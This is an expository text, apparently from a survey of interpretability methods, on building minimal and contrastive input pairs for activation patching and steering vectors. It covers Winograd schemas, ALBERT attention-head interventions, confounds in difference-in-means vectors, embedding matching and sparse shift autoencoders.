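In IOI, any name can take any role, but other tasks choose names for a particular property. The pronoun task that Arora and colleagues added to CausalGym has pairs such as "John walked because", with the answer "he", and "Jane walked because", with the answer "she".

Replacing a man's name with "Jane" gives a looser pair than "guard" and "guards", which are the singular and plural of the same noun. Exchanging the names also changes who the sentence is about, how common the name is, and which well-known people the model associates with it. Averaging over many names does not remove general differences between men's and women's names, such as the occupations they tend to appear with in the training text. A difference-in-means vector from these pairs may therefore contain stereotypes about men and women as well as the information needed to choose a pronoun.

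Comparing runs on a pair such as "John" and "James" would help measure the effect of changing who is named without changing the pronoun, since both names call for "he". Tanyel and Ayvaz use the same kind of control for grammatical number.

The answer is also less certain than in an agreement pair. "John walked because she" is grammatical if "she" refers to someone else, so the task can only require the model to favor "he" more strongly after "John" than after "Jane".

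Researchers can balance gender when it is not the property under study. In *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Davis (2016) gives the example "The girls were bullying the boys, so we rescued them" and suggests including the same sentence with the girls and boys exchanged. An assumption about which group is more likely to bully the other then helps in one version and misleads in the other. Balancing gender does not help with "John" and "Jane", where gender is what the researcher wants to change.

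### Winograd schemas

In the examples so far, a name or its repetition settles the answer. In a Winograd schema, the names stay the same and one other word changes what a pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque proposed these pairs as a test of machine intelligence, and named them after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis. The most famous one is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
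- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. No rule of grammar determines this. A reader has to know that an object fails to fit when the object is too large or the container too small. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list the conditions that a pair must meet:

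1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. A reader naturally takes the pronoun to refer to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. The choice does not follow simply from what a word can apply to.
5. It does not follow from which words often occur together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so much so that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

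Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, add that the pronoun must agree with both noun phrases in number and gender. Otherwise, agreement alone would show which noun phrase the pronoun refers to.

The trophy and the suitcase meet these conditions, since both can be large or small. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, fails the fourth condition because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternative, fails the fifth because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could find the answer without understanding the sentence.

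The pairing removes all clues that do not depend on the changed word. For example, a program that always picks the most recent noun chooses the suitcase both times, so it is right once and wrong once. The test presents one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so the program's expected accuracy is 50%. Attractors serve the same purpose in agreement pairs.

### Why there are so few schemas

The standard collection contains only 285 sentences. Its makers originally expected schemas to be easy to write, with a limited vocabulary being enough to generate large numbers of them. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and reliably producing about three schemas an hour.

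Kocijan and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the way English uses pronouns. A pronoun often has a preferred reading that common sense cannot override. One of their examples changes the second half of the trophy sentence to "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small". Here "it" can hardly mean the suitcase, even though only that reading makes sense. Similarly, if a text mentions Barbara's two sons, then says that Ann is childless, and continues with "Her children are in elementary school", readers take "her" to mean Ann and notice a contradiction. The collection omits several ideas because no natural wording could be found for them.

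Templates are little help for pronoun pairs because someone has to check each new combination by hand. A new noun can replace "guard" in almost any agreement sentence, but replacing "trophy" with "elephant" would create a new clue, because people associate elephants with being large.

Lo and colleagues call the format over-constrained and cite the small collection as evidence. Another, simpler reason for the exact figure is that the collection had become a standard, and its maintainers stopped changing it to keep results comparable. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015, but they remain unpublished. Many papers report results on only the first 273 sentences, also for comparability.

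Winogrande, a much larger collection, relies on crowd workers. Its makers filtered out sentences that a program could solve from superficial associations between words. Interventions need both halves of a pair, but the filter judged sentences one at a time and often removed one half while keeping the other. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) found only 1,361 intact pairs among the 9,248 filtered sentences they started from in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*.

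### Following one context word through a model

Yamakoshi and colleagues studied how a single word, such as "large" or "small", determines what a pronoun refers to. In most schemas, this word comes after the pronoun, so a left-to-right model cannot use it when processing the pronoun. They therefore used masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

One pair is "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful" and the same sentence with "available" in place of "successful". The blank replaces the pronoun, and the model scores "Paul" and "George" as possible fillers. The right answer is Paul in the first sentence and George in the second.

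The dataset has 200 sentence pairs, 38 from the original Winograd Schema Challenge and 162 from Winogrande. It includes only sentences in which both noun phrases come before the blank and the verb after the blank shows whether its subject is singular or plural. The sentences were edited by hand so that both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens.

Each pair also has variants that serve as controls:

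| Version | First sentence | Second sentence | What can settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available | the meaning of the last word |
| syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___ | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't ___ | the number of the verb |
| context and syntax | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful | They tried to call George but ___ wasn't available | both |
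| synonym | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available | nothing changes: both mean George |

The syntax version hides the last word, so only agreement remains. The synonym version changes a word without changing the answer, which shows whether patching has an effect merely because the words differ.

The context version was hard for the models. Under the strict measure, a model must prefer the right name in both sentences of a pair, so one that always answers "Paul" scores zero. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best of the models with accessible activations, passed 31.5% of the context pairs and 88.5% of the syntax pairs. On a weaker measure, which only requires the preference to shift in the right direction, it scored 81.5% on the context pairs, where a model that ignores the context would score 50%. People scored 94.1% on the strict measure.

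Yamakoshi and colleagues scored pairs and used models without additional training on problems of this kind, so their scores are not directly comparable to the 90.1% that a system had reached on the challenge's standard sentences by late 2019. That system had such training and received credit for each sentence separately.

They ran their main interventions on ALBERT, and only on pairs where it gave strictly correct answers in both the context and the syntax versions. That leaves at most 63 of the 200 pairs. For each pair, they patched activations from one sentence's run into the other's and measured the effect with an odds ratio:

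$$E = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\textit{Paul})\,/\,P_{\text{before}}(\textit{George})}{P_{\text{after}}(\textit{Paul})\,/\,P_{\text{after}}(\textit{George})}.$$

If the model gives Paul 4 times the probability of George before the intervention and half the probability of George after it, then $E$ is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8. For single-token names, the logarithm of $E$ is the drop in the logit difference.

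Replacing the whole activation at one token showed at which layers information moves between tokens. In the early layers, replacing the activation at the context word was enough to reverse the answer, but this effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Replacements began to affect the answer at the blank from layer 6, at other words in the sentence from layer 7, and at the two names from layer 9. For the synonym pairs, replacements had no significant effect anywhere.

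Yamakoshi and colleagues then intervened on single attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, which it compares with the keys of other tokens to decide where to attend, and a value, which is the information it passes on. They replaced these vectors separately, as well as the head's output. ALBERT has 64 heads and reuses the same weights in every layer, so they could follow one head through the whole model. In 23 heads, replacing the output had a significant effect in at least one layer and position. The main route runs as follows:

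1. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the context word to other parts of the sentence. In the example about Paul and George, one of these places is the comma or the words around "tried to call".
2. Heads 45 and 53 pass it on to the two names.
3. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the blank to one of the names, which determines the answer.

In the syntax version, information about number takes a shorter route, directly from the verb to the blank. Interventions at the blank have the strongest effect from about layer 7. Some heads take part in both versions. Head 8, for instance, carries information from the verb to the blank when only agreement is available. But many heads matter at other words only in the context version, or at the blank only in the syntax version.

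Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the longer route may build a "situation model", a representation of the people involved and what each of them is trying to do. The language model might instead rely on associations between words, as when "was tasty" favors "pie" over "boat" whatever else the sentence contains. They tested for this by comparing the initial vector of the context word with those of the two names. The more similar name was the right answer in both sentences for only about 16% of all pairs, and for 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that the language model solved. This makes simple associations an unlikely explanation, but later layers could contain subtler ones.

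The syntax control also doesn't control for distance, since the verb always comes directly after the blank while the context word comes later. This distance, rather than the difference between grammar and meaning, could explain part of the contrast between a short route and a long one. The list of heads may also be incomplete, because replacing one head at a time misses heads that can substitute for each other.

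### Which ability Winograd pairs measure

Even a complete account of this mechanism would cover only some pronouns. Number and gender often show what a pronoun refers to in ordinary text, but Winograd schemas exclude such pronouns by design. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) tested whether success on these schemas carries over to pronouns in natural text.

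Porada compared two systems on eleven datasets, always as a choice between two candidates. One was Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model that received 32 solved examples in its prompt. The other was Maverick, which its developers trained specifically to find expressions that refer to the same thing. If Winograd schemas were simply harder cases of the same task, the system that did better on them should also do better on ordinary pronouns. The results went the other way:

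| Dataset | Source of the sentences | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | Winograd schemas | 82% | 71% |
| OntoGUM | natural text of many genres | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo | English exams | 88% | 94% |

One possible explanation for the reversal is that the language model makes too little use of gender and number, which are never needed to solve Winograd schemas. Porada tested this by adding statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to prompts from another dataset of natural text. Accuracy rose only from 86% to 87% when the statements gave gender, and fell to 85% when they gave number. So the model was not simply missing this information, and the reason for the reversal is still unknown.

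Porada concludes that datasets about the same linguistic phenomenon can draw on different abilities. Winograd schemas mainly test whether a system can choose the more plausible reading when grammar allows both. Yamakoshi and colleagues found partly separate routes in ALBERT, which fits this conclusion. A researcher who patches only between Winograd pairs may find how a model weighs plausibility but miss the parts of the model that match "she" to "Jane".

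## Why a pair that differs in only one property is hard to build

"Author" and "authors" make a good pair because a single letter changes the noun's number. Most other properties have no ending of their own, so to vary them researchers have to swap a word that expresses several properties at once or write two different texts. The two inputs then usually differ in more than the intended property.

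### One changed word, several changed properties

A small change in wording can change several properties, as when CausalGym replaces "No athlete" with "The athlete". "Every athlete" would be a closer match for "No athlete" because neither phrase refers to a particular person, but "no" is still a more common word than "every".

Names are harder to match. Many pairs differ in frequency as well as gender, and they also differ in origin if the men's names are mostly English and the women's include "Chiara" and "Ingrid". A tokenizer may also keep "John" as one token and split "Chiara" into two. Researchers can check frequency, origin and token count in advance, but they can't match everything a model has learned about people with those names.

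Some properties can be varied by swapping an adjective for its opposite. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old", with 100 subjects for each property. Averaging the activation differences over the subjects removes what is specific to any one subject. However, every age pair contrasts the same two adjectives, so every difference also includes anything else that separates "old" from "young", such as the sense of "old" in "an old friend". Adding pairs with "elderly" and "youthful" would make the vector depend less on these two words.

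Removing one difference can create another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining" as an example of data for steering sentiment. The two sentences differ in mood, weather and the presence of "not". Keeping the weather the same would give "I am not happy today because it is sunny", which is odd, and a model may react to the oddness just as it may react to the error in a grammaticality pair. Writing Winograd schemas involved the same conflict between tight control and natural wording.

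### Properties with no word to swap

No single word makes a text polite, truthful or a refusal. "Could you please close the door?" is more polite than "Close the door", but it is also twice as long and phrased as a question. Extending the command to "Close the door right this minute" equalizes the word count but adds urgency.

The differences grow when researchers write each side freely. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed vectors for five traits from 50 pairs of prompts each. Four of their example pairs show how much can change along with the trait:

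| Trait | Low side | High side | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| formality | Text a friend about how the quarter went. | Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance. | the reader, the medium and probably the length of the answer |
| politeness | Reply bluntly to someone who criticized you. | Respond diplomatically to criticism from a colleague. | whether the critic is a colleague |
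| truthfulness | Make up plausible-sounding details about this event. | Provide an accurate factual summary of this event. | the task, which is inventing or summarizing |
| sentiment | Write a negative review of a product you disliked. | Write an enthusiastic review of a product you loved. | the strength of the feeling |

These prompts are also instructions to produce a trait, not examples of it. A vector from the first row may therefore represent the instruction to write formally instead of formality in a text. The vector from the truthfulness pair could also separate fiction from reporting, rather than lies from honest statements, because a model that makes up details on request isn't deceiving anyone.

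Refusal is hard to isolate because it depends on what the user asks. "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I wash a car?" differ in one word, and a model might refuse the first and answer the second. But the requests also differ in topic and in whether they are harmful. A researcher could instead write a refusal and a helpful reply to the same request. The topic then matches, but refusals tend to be shorter and more alike than helpful replies.

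In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sides, and warn that the resulting vector may encode these instead of the intended concept. Careful writing can control some of them. The sentence pairs in *Persona Non Grata* (2026), 200 for each of five personality traits, match in length, topic and syntactic structure. Such matching covers only the differences the researchers thought of.

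### An activation as a sum of properties

A simple model shows what these extra differences do to a vector. Suppose that the activation $h$ is a sum of directions, one for each property of the input:

$$h = Ac = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + c_3 a_3 + \dots$$

Here $c$ is the list of the input's properties, with $c_1$ giving the value of the first, $c_2$ the value of the second, and so on. The columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in which the model represents them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use this model for the activation at the last token after the final layer. The difference between a source input $s$ and a base input $b$ is then

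$$h(s) - h(b) = A\,\big(c(s) - c(b)\big).$$

Subtracting one input's activation from the other's cancels every property that has the same value in both. If only number changes, and its value goes from 0 for singular to 1 for plural, the difference is exactly the direction for number. If other properties change too, the difference also includes their directions.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of two descriptions of glasses, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same, but the judgment, color and texture change. The difference vector is therefore a sum of three directions, which can't be separated using that vector alone.

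### Which confounds an average removes

A difference-in-means vector averages many such differences. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of a singular and a plural input. The plural input is longer than the singular one in 80 pairs and shorter in 20, always by the same amount. Writing $a_{\text{num}}$ for the direction of number and $a_{\text{len}}$ for the direction of that change in length, the mean is

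$$d_{\text{mean}} = 0.8\,(a_{\text{num}} + a_{\text{len}}) + 0.2\,(a_{\text{num}} - a_{\text{len}}) = a_{\text{num}} + 0.6\,a_{\text{len}}.$$

Adding this vector to an activation pushes the model towards plural verbs, but also towards whatever it does in longer inputs.

The researcher can remove the second term by discarding 60 of the 80 pairs in which the plural input is longer. That leaves 20 pairs of each kind, and their length terms cancel if the length differences are also the same size on average. If the plural input is ten words longer in half of the pairs and two words shorter in the other half, it is still four words longer on average.

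Collecting more pairs does not help if the imbalance stays the same. Ten thousand pairs with the same 80-to-20 split still leave a length term of $0.6\,a_{\text{len}}$. More pairs help only when the confound varies at random. If the plural input were equally likely to be longer or shorter, this term would typically be about $0.1\,a_{\text{len}}$ with 100 pairs and $0.01\,a_{\text{len}}$ with 10,000.

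If the plural input is longer in every pair, the mean difference is $a_{\text{num}} + a_{\text{len}}$, and no selection from those pairs can separate the two directions. Separating them requires some pairs in which the two properties change differently. For instance, averaging a difference of $a_{\text{num}} + a_{\text{len}}$ with one of $a_{\text{num}} - a_{\text{len}}$ gives $a_{\text{num}}$. Joshi and colleagues have a method that works without clean pairs, but it has a similar requirement. For any two properties that vary in their data, some pairs must change the first but not the second, and others must change the second but not the first.

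English plurals are usually less common than their singulars, which comes close to a confound of this kind. Researchers could weaken it by including nouns such as "parent", whose plural is more common than its singular. For refusal, they could similarly include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Without such examples, a vector computed from requests cannot separate refusal from the harmfulness that causes it.

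In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of topic imbalance by deliberately creating one. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the benchmark's instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the mean activation over all classes from the concept's mean activation, a variant of difference-in-means, and used the result to steer a model. AxBench rates the output from 0 to 2 on each of concept expression, instruction following and fluency, and combines the ratings into one score.

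The imbalance cut the score from 0.565 to 0.306. The steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, so its component along that direction was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. When Xenos and colleagues removed that component, the score rose to 0.583. The skewed examples therefore still contained enough information about the concepts, and the added topic component caused the loss.

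Imbalances can also arise after the inputs are written, when researchers select examples by how the model behaves. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. To isolate good reasoning, researchers might subtract the average activation on failures from the average on successes. If most failures have the same label, the groups also differ in their labels, and the vector mainly captures a preference for one answer. One remedy is to give both groups the same mix of labels. The same problem can affect grammar pairs if researchers drop prompts that the model gets wrong but keep their partners.

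### What pairing contributes

It might seem that matching each plural input with its own singular gives a cleaner vector than comparing two groups. In fact, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group means, which does not depend on which source belongs to which base. Suppose that one of the numbers in the activation is 3 for "author", 7 for "authors", 5 for "guard" and 9 for "guards". Exchanging the partners changes the individual differences but not their mean:

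| Pairing | First difference | Second difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| same noun | authors − author = 7 − 3 = 4 | guards − guard = 9 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
| nouns exchanged | guards − author = 9 − 3 = 6 | authors − guard = 7 − 5 = 2 | 4 |

Pairing helps because it balances the content of the two groups. Each group contains one input about an author and one about a guard, so the nouns cancel regardless of order. If the plural group contained "pilots" and "sailors" instead, the mean difference would also include the difference in occupation. Two unmatched groups with the same mix of lengths and topics can therefore give a cleaner vector than matched pairs in which one side is always longer.

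Pairing is useful for more than computing the mean. Wang, Cowley and colleagues point out the same equality, but they compute the differences one pair at a time so that they can inspect the quality of each. Activation patching depends on pairing even more, because each patch transfers all the differences between its two inputs, including those that would cancel in an average over the dataset.

### Age pairs that also changed gender

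Such an unwanted direction is visible in an example from image generation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) use image generators in which a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token and a second part produces an image from these vectors. They add a multiple of a difference-in-means vector to the encoded prompt. Increasing the multiple should gradually make the person in the image look older while leaving everything else the same.

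A language model writes the pairs of prompts. When these pairs also linked age to gender, as in "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man", the resulting vector made people in the images look older but also changed their apparent gender. The additive model predicts this because the difference between the paired prompts contains both a direction from young to old and one from woman to man.

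Ekin and Gandelsman corrected this with two changes. They asked the language model for balanced pairs such as "young person" and "old person", and averaged only over the tokens for "young" and "old", not the rest of the sentence. The new vector changed age with much less effect on gender. Because they describe the two changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The second change may not be enough. A text encoder combines information from different tokens, so its vector for "old" in "old man" may contain some information about gender. Even "old person" may be unbalanced if the encoder associates old people with men more than it does young people. In the additive model, $c$ describes the properties that the encoder infers from a text. These can differ even when the texts match in everything a researcher can check.

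### How hard such pairs are to build

Researchers disagree about how hard these pairs are to build. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) write that constructing sentences that differ in a single concept is "highly non-trivial, even for human annotators", because meaning is complex and context must be precisely controlled. They cite earlier studies in support. For their own experiments, they reused 27 sets of pairs from one of these studies, each for a concept with two values.

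Liu and colleagues needed clean pairs because they compared the difference vector for each of 27 concepts with classifiers trained to recognize each concept. If the theory is right, a vector should align with the classifier for its own concept and not with the other 26. If the pairs for two concepts also differed in length, each concept's vector could partly align with the other's classifier, which would confound the test.

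Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), however, call constructing contrastive pairs "simple in practice" in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they attach the correct answer to a question for one side of the pair and an incorrect answer for the other. Their recipe for new tasks is to choose the incorrect answer closest in meaning to the correct one. For general helpfulness, they use the same prompt with a response that people preferred and with a lower-quality one.

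They also tested whether pairs from the general recipe work as well as their earlier pairs. On Llama2-7B-Chat, average accuracy over five tasks was 56.0% without steering, 61.3% with the earlier pairs and 61.5% with the new ones. This supports their claim for their purpose of raising scores, but it doesn't show that the pairs differ only in correctness.

The distinction matters for BoolQ, one of their tasks, because its answers are "yes" or "no", so a pair that changes the answer from wrong to right also changes one of these words into the other. If "yes" were correct for 80% of the questions, a difference-in-means vector would contain the direction for correctness plus 0.6 times the direction from "no" to "yes", as in the example with length.

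The imbalance would also affect the method Feng and colleagues use, which steers selected single numbers in the activations instead of adding such a vector. They rank each number by how consistently it is higher, or lower, on the correct side of the pairs. A number that only distinguished "yes" from "no" would be consistent in 80% of the pairs, so it could rank highly despite being unrelated to correctness. If the test questions had the same imbalance, steering towards "yes" might raise accuracy.

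Wang, Cowley and colleagues consider it easier to think of a contrast for a behavior than for a word. A single question can receive both a refusal and an answer, but there is no obvious pair of responses that differ in the concept "bank". They therefore use clues from a guessing game. "Money, finance, teller, account" points to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to "treasury". Both lists start with the same two clues to stay within one topic.

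For each pair of target words, the language model GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists in this fixed format, but only about 130 passed the filters. The filters removed lists that gave the answer away, differed in length by more than two tokens, or failed one of six checks by GPT-4o. They also removed near-duplicates and pairs that the steered model did not represent distinctly enough, so the survival rate only partly reflects how hard the pairs are to write. The remaining pairs are contrast pairs rather than minimal pairs, because "teller" and "bonds" differ in much more than which institution they suggest.

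Feng and colleagues are right that contrast pairs are easy to make, especially where a dataset already supplies right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' claim that minimal pairs are hard to build holds for most properties of meaning, but it is too broad for grammatical number, where a template and a list of nouns can produce hundreds. Whether a minimal pair is easy to build depends mainly on whether the language has a way to express the property separately from other properties.

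### Where the additive model may fail

The additive model assumes that changing a property has the same effect whatever the other properties are. "Not" is a counterexample. It makes "I am happy" more negative and "I am sad" more positive. In the additive model, "not" would add the same vector to both:

$$h(\textit{not happy}) - h(\textit{happy}) = h(\textit{not sad}) - h(\textit{sad}).$$

Adding "not" makes a happy sentence sadder and a sad sentence happier. If the activation also represents the mood of the whole sentence, "not" cannot change the activation in the same way in both cases. Balancing the dataset with equal numbers of happy and sad sentences would make this harder to notice, because the two effects on mood would cancel in the mean and "not" would appear to have no effect on mood. A researcher could find the problem by comparing the differences for happy and sad sentences before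 averaging them.

The effect of a property can also depend on how clearly a text expresses it. Liu and colleagues derive a version of the additive model from assumptions about how text is generated and how a model learns to predict it. In this version, the activation just before the output is approximately linear in the log probabilities of each combination of properties given the text. The approximation is good only when the text leaves little doubt about its properties.

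The length of the difference vector can therefore vary even among pairs that change only politeness. Raising the probability that a text is polite from 10% to 90% increases the log probability by about 2.2, while raising it from 1% to 99% increases it by about 4.6. The second pair's difference vector is about twice as long, so it has about twice the influence on the mean. A few pairs with exaggerated politeness could dominate a vector meant to represent ordinary politeness.

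The assumption of linearity also has a weaker theoretical basis in the middle of a model than at the last layer, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues chose the last layer. Steering is usually done at earlier layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath, for example, add their vectors at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where many later layers can still transform the result.

Even if activations are sums, there may be more than one way to split them into parts. A model probably represents more properties than there are numbers in an activation, so some directions must be combinations of others. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and three properties had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) between two activations could then mean that the third property changed, or that the first two changed together.

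Joshi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by considering only the properties that vary within their pairs and assuming that none of the directions for these properties is a combination of the others. If a researcher knows that the third property is the same in both inputs, a difference of (1, 1) can only mean that the first two changed. Holding more properties fixed therefore makes a difference easier to interpret, even when several others still change.

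## What researchers use when clean pairs are not available

Researchers who study refusal, politeness or truthfulness can rarely change the property by swapping one word. Some have a language model write the pairs, or match existing examples. Others accept pairs that differ in several properties and separate the changes afterwards, or edit the activation instead of the text. Each substitute requires an assumption that a true minimal pair does not, and that assumption determines which confounds can remain.

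### Pairs written by a language model

The simplest substitute is to ask a language model to rewrite a text so that one property changes and the rest stays the same. These two goals are in tension, since the edit must be large enough to change the property but no larger than necessary.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models meet both demands. They tested explanations of decisions on tabular data, not sentence pairs. In one experiment, a model reads a person's age and education and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. It must then edit these details so that its prediction would change. An edit is valid if the model reverses its prediction when it reads the new details in a fresh conversation. Mayne and colleagues collected predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they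 also knew the smallest edit that would have worked.

When the prompt did not mention the size of the edit, the seven models produced valid edits in 97.14% of cases on average. When the prompt included a request for the smallest edit that would work, validity fell to 36.30%. Without that request, the valid edits were often far too large. On a similar dataset of house prices, when OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough for its prediction to change, it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. Across three datasets, the models found the exact smallest edit in 2.9% of cases without the request and in 14.9% with it.

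These figures do not apply directly to sentence pairs, because a model that rewrites a polite request as a blunt one does not have to predict its own decisions. The seven models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the two kinds of failure need different checks. A classifier or a second language model can discard pairs in which the property did not change. Edits that change too much are harder to catch, because a filter only detects the unwanted differences someone thought to look for.

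### Filtering pairs by the model's response

Some filters use the response of the model under study. In one informal experiment, for example, a researcher wanted to find where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B represents that a mistake has occurred. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers and sometimes breaks off with "Wait" or "Actually" to correct a mistake.

The pairs came from the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. A program cut each solution off about halfway, kept one copy as it was, and changed the last number in the other copy to create an error. The researcher then compared the two copies' logits for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" as the next word. Only pairs in which the error raised these logits by more than 3 on average stayed in the dataset, which left about 21,000 of 49,000.

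Such a filter is useful because patching between the two runs has no difference to restore if the model continues in the same way after both texts. But the filter also selects the sample by its outcome. Suppose that the error raises the scores by 5 in the 40 pairs that pass the filter and by 1 in the 60 that fail. The average is 2.6 over all pairs, but 5 over those that pass. Any result from the filtered set describes errors to which the model reacts strongly, and may not hold for others.

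The filter can also create a confound that was not in the original pairs. Suppose the program raises half the numbers and lowers the other half by the same amounts, so that number size is balanced. If the model detects increases more often than decreases, the altered texts that pass the filter will contain larger numbers, on average, than their originals. A difference-in-means vector from these pairs will then include a direction for large numbers.

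In this experiment, stricter and looser thresholds gave nearly the same direction. This is only mildly reassuring, because every threshold favors pairs with a strong reaction. The researcher also checked samples of unaltered solutions, which gave more useful evidence. Among these, the direction was most active on a mistake that the model had made itself and then failed to correct. The direction therefore does more than predict the word "Wait", although one example cannot show how many mistakes it misses.

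Researchers can avoid selecting by outcome if they filter on the text alone. Here, they could check whether the changed number makes the step wrong, and report the model's reaction as a result.

### Matching examples that already exist

Sometimes researchers have many examples on both sides of a property but no pairs. This is the normal situation with photographs, because nobody can turn a handwritten 2 into a 3 and keep every stroke. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, therefore match existing images by their embeddings, the vectors that an image model computes for whole images. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the embeddings of images that show 2 and $e'_1, \dots, e'_n$ those of images that show 3, they choose the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the smallest total distance:

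$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert e_k - e'_{\pi(k)} \rVert.$$

This is known as an assignment problem. A small example shows why it differs from simply pairing whatever is closest. Let A and B be images of 2, and C and D images of 3, with these distances:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

B and C are the closest pair, but matching them leaves A with D, for a total distance of 12. Matching A with C and B with D lowers the total to 11, so the assignment uses those pairs.

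The method assumes that images with nearby embeddings differ only in the number they show. Sonthalia and colleagues call their pairs approximate because a matched 2 and 3 can still differ in slant or stroke width.

If each example has exactly one partner, the choice of partners doesn't affect a difference-in-means vector. That choice does change the differences between individual pairs, and Sonthalia and colleagues study whether these differences point in the same direction. They set one pair aside, average the differences of all the others, and compute the cosine similarity between this average and the difference of the pair they set aside. They repeat this for every pair and compare the results with those for randomly drawn pairs.

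They tested 46 image models on ten contrasts, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. For each contrast, they divided the images into groups they call regimes, such as handwritten digits, raised fingers and rendered spheres, and matched images only within a regime. Within regimes, the differences between matched images agreed more than the random baseline in 99.1% of tests. A direction computed in one regime agreed with the differences in another in only 52.2% of tests.

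The first figure does not show that the pairs are clean, because any consistent difference between two groups gives the paired differences a common direction. If the photographs of dirty kitchens were also darker, for example, brightness would contribute to the agreement. The comparison across regimes is a stricter test, because a confound would have to recur in the second regime to raise the agreement. Sonthalia and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that many models represent the same concept separately in each regime, but imperfect matches could also explain part of the gap.

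*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) applies matching to text. It collects activations at individual tokens from a positive and a negative dataset and pairs them by nearest-neighbor search. A plain nearest-neighbor search can use an example twice. In the table above, it would match both A and B to C and leave out D. This changes the balance between the groups and can change the mean. However, instead of averaging the differences between paired activations, the paper trains a sparse autoencoder on them to find the separate directions they contain, an approach that builds on the work of Joshi and colleagues.

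### Separating several changes with a sparse autoencoder

Joshi and colleagues use pairs that differ in several unknown properties. In the additive model, the difference between a pair's activations is a sum of directions, one for each property that changed. They train a Sparse Shift Autoencoder on many such differences to try to recover the individual directions.

An encoder $r$ turns each difference vector $\delta$ into a list of numbers, ideally one for each property that changed. A decoder $q$ multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results, plus a constant vector. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that solve

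$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_1 \le \beta.$$

The first part requires the decoder to rebuild the differences accurately. The second part limits the average sum of the absolute values in the list, which pushes many of them to zero. The theory uses the number of non-zero entries, but gradient descent cannot minimize a count directly. An ordinary SAE has a similar objective but works on single activations. Differences leave fewer properties to separate because everything the two inputs share has canceled.

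The limit is essential because accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the right directions. Suppose the pairs vary in grammatical number and length. A decoder with the directions $a_{\text{num}}$ and $a_{\text{len}}$ can rebuild every difference, but so can one with $a_{\text{num}} + a_{\text{len}}$ and $a_{\text{num}} - a_{\text{len}}$, since half their sum is $a_{\text{num}}$ and half their difference is $a_{\text{len}}$. Without the limit, the method recovers the properties only up to a linear mixture.

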